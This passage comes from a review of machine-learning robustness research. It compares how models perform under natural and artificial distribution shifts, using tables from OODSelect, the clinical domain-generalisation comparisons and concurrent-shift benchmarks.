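The search can't try every subset, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty for straying from the chosen size. The team treated a correlation below −0.3 as a negative relation. These are the largest subsets they found at about that level:

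| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest negative subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects, from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
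| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The paper's abstract mentions subsets containing over half the shifted data, but in this table only the X-ray subset is that large. The X-ray models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four public datasets and tested on a fifth. The correlation was +0.86 on all the test images and −0.60 on the selected 55,000.

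The selected X-rays differed from the full set in several recorded attributes, including the patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices such as tubes and lines. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. These differences are statistically significant but modest, and they don't identify the cue, if there is one. For the photographs, the team asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to rely on.

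### Does selecting for a negative relation presuppose the answer?

OODSelect searches for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising in itself. But the correlation remained negative on new models, where a chance correlation would have disappeared. On the X-rays, it weakened but stayed negative when the search and the check used different families of networks. Random subsets had a positive correlation, like the full data, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

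The size of a subset can overstate how often better models do worse. Suppose that, in a test set of 100 examples, more accurate models do better on 40, worse by the same amount on 20, and no differently on the other 40. The overall relation is positive, but if the search drops 30 of the first 40 examples, the relation on the remaining 70 is negative. The subset then makes up 70% of the test set, although better models do worse on only 20% of it. The 77% for chest X-rays could exaggerate the problem in the same way.

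A stable negative relation may also come from wrong test labels rather than a spurious cue, because better models disagree with wrong labels more often. With two classes, a model that identifies the true class 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time, while a model that is right 80% of the time matches it 20% of the time. Testing new models would show the same pattern.

The near-zero correlation among the most misclassified examples shows that the search isn't merely collecting hard examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that it also rules out label noise, but nearly every model gets these examples wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Asking radiologists to relabel a sample of the selected X-rays would be a better check for label noise.

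The preprint's abstract says the overall positive relation is "often" an artifact of pooling varied examples. The published abstract says only that it "can be" one, and the checks support this weaker wording.

In their benchmark audit, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend testing on datasets without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to ignore a cue, because a method gains nothing from ignoring a cue that still works in the test. But datasets selected this way can't show how common harmful cues are. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of real deployments chosen without first checking for accuracy on the line.

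Accuracy on the line and harmful shortcuts can therefore coexist. An upward line is evidence that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also have higher average accuracy under that particular shift. Those models may still do worse on patients without a chest tube or patients at another hospital.

### The same methods on both kinds of shift

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* by running the same methods on natural and controlled shifts. They tested ordinary training and seven specialised methods, including IRM, V-REx and group DRO, on intensive-care records from several regions and chest X-rays from four sites.

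One study first trained models on some regions or sites and tested them on another, leaving the data unchanged. It then created four kinds of artificial shift. The first added a yes-or-no feature that copied the label but was sometimes flipped. The second added noise correlated with the label to an existing feature. The last two sampled patients so that a feature such as gender was correlated with the label, with that feature visible to the model in one and hidden in the other.

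For the copied label, the test environment always had an agreement rate of 10%. The three training environments came in three versions:

| Version | Agreement rates in training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 100%, 90%, 80% | 90% |
| Medium cue | 80%, 70%, 60% | 70% |
| No cue on average | 60%, 50%, 40% | 50% |

No specialised method consistently beat ordinary training by a significant margin on the real differences between X-ray sites. The specialised methods made small gains on some of the artificial shifts in the intensive-care records, but only when the spurious correlation was strong. In the last version in the table, the added feature is useless in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not encourage the model to rely on it and the other methods have nothing to correct.

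When the team made the disease more common in one gender than the other, the specialised methods also failed to produce fairer models without lowering overall performance.

Success on an inserted cue was therefore a poor predictor of success at a new hospital. The comparison is imperfect, because the gains came from intensive-care records and the clearest negative result came from X-rays. The lack of gains on natural data could mean either that the methods fail to remove harmful cues or that the data contain none.

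One way to tell these apart is to compare the results with those of ordinary models that the team trained on data from the test site itself, as an informal upper limit on what any method could achieve. If a model trained elsewhere comes close to that limit, specialised methods have little room to improve on it. If it falls far short and the specialised methods don't help, either they have failed to deal with the shift or the shift involves something that a model could not learn from any training data collected elsewhere.

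The validation environment had an agreement rate of 50%. One of the two ways of choosing settings used this environment to pick the model, which leaks information about the reversed test.

### Do gains under one shift carry over to another?

Two very large experiments address this question, and their summaries suggest different answers. Wiles and colleagues studied the removal of a correlation and two other shifts, in which some values of an attribute such as colour were rare in training or missing from it. They used synthetic images of shapes and objects as well as Camelyon17 and wildlife photographs.

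Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet and randomly altering the training images often helped under more than one shift, but the best method depended on the shift. When the attribute was correlated with the label, the most consistent improvement came from using CycleGAN, a generative model, to redraw training images with a different value of the attribute. When some values were rare, pretraining helped most consistently. They concluded that there is no easy way to choose the best approach in advance.

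CycleGAN's success also depended on knowing which attribute to change, and many developers lack that information. It is therefore better suited to a known cue than to an unknown difference between hospitals.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the same three shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. For example, shape could correlate with colour in training while some background colours appeared only in the test. They evaluated 26 methods across more than 100,000 models and concluded that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others.

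Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts tested, and adding the other two barely lowered accuracy further. But only 1% of the training examples went against the correlation. The shift would probably have been easier with more such examples, so the order of difficulty depends partly on the chosen strength of the correlation.

The claim that gains carry over is weaker for natural data. Of the 168 pairs of training and test sets, 165 were controlled and only three were natural: Camelyon17, wildlife photographs and satellite images. The published averages allow a comparison between the two groups. These are accuracies, in per cent, for some of the methods:

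| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Natural, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 62.4 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Image alterations: RandAugment | 71.5 | 51.9 | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Image alterations: AutoAugment | 69.7 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 70.3 |
| SagNet | 61.1 | 54.3 | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| CausIRL-C | 64.2 | 54.4 | 82.0 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 48.2 | 81.2 | 64.4 |
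| IRM | 59.8 | 39.5 | 80.3 | 57.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 49.6 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 70.9 |

Among networks trained from scratch, ten methods beat ordinary ResNet-18 on the controlled data, but all of them except CausIRL-C scored below it on the natural data. All four ways of altering the training images gained at least 6 points on the controlled data and lost points on the natural data. Most of the losses on the natural data are small compared with the published margins of error, about 2 points for each score, so they are better read as a lack of improvement than as proof of harm.

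With pretraining, results on controlled and natural data agree more closely. Every method that beat ResNet-18 on the controlled data also beat it on the natural data. But most of the methods that did worse than ResNet-18 on the controlled data also beat it on the natural data, including the vision transformer, which came first there. Across all 20 trained networks and methods, the rank correlation between controlled and natural accuracy is about 0.29 without pretraining and 0.54 with it. A good result on controlled data is some evidence of a good result on natural data, but a weak basis for choosing between methods.

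The benefit of pretraining carried over most reliably from controlled to natural data. Pretraining raised the accuracy of all 20 by 10 to 29 points on the controlled sets and by 8 to 22 on the natural ones.

A gain that carries over may not come from relying less on a cue. Jeon and colleagues found that altering the training images also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so part of the benefit is general ability. Accuracy on the line has the same ambiguity, because a more capable model can do better everywhere while using the shortcut as much as before. Reporting aligned and conflicting accuracy separately for every method would show how much of each gain came from using the cue less.

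The gap between controlled and natural data was widest for models that had no training on the task and received only an image and a list of possible labels. These seven models, which included CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82% on the controlled data and 32% on the natural data. GPT-4o scored highest on the natural data, at only 45%. These are older models, and the gap probably has more to do with subject matter than with shortcuts, because finding a tumour in a tissue slide takes special knowledge and recognising a coloured square does not.

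### Why the two kinds of shift reward different methods

Natural benchmarks often change something other than the correlation between a feature and the label. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates *correlation shift*, where that correlation changes, from *diversity shift*, where the test data contain kinds of input absent from the training data. It classifies PACS and VLCS as diversity shift. In PACS, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may fail on sketches because it has never seen one, so a method that removes reliance on a spurious cue won't necessarily help.

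*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that the cues in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are simple and shift strongly between environments, which suits methods that compare environments or groups. Shifts like those in DomainBed can be subtle and spread across many features, so these comparisons provide less information.

Even with an inserted cue, different methods may score about the same if there is plenty of data. In that paper's version of Colored MNIST, with 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69% on the shifted test, IRM scored 72%, and a model that saw only greyscale images scored 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%.

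The same gap between artificial and natural shifts appears in methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such algorithms on 29 datasets. The algorithms worked on artificially corrupted images, which most earlier studies had relied on, but performed poorly on natural shifts.

The most informative comparison would simulate one specific change and then test the same model where that change has really happened. Subbaswamy and colleagues came close when they tested their sepsis model at a second hospital that ordered more lactate tests, but they compared only one pair of hospitals. The large comparisons cover far more models, but their controlled and natural data involve different tasks, so they can't show whether a simulated drop in performance matches a real one.
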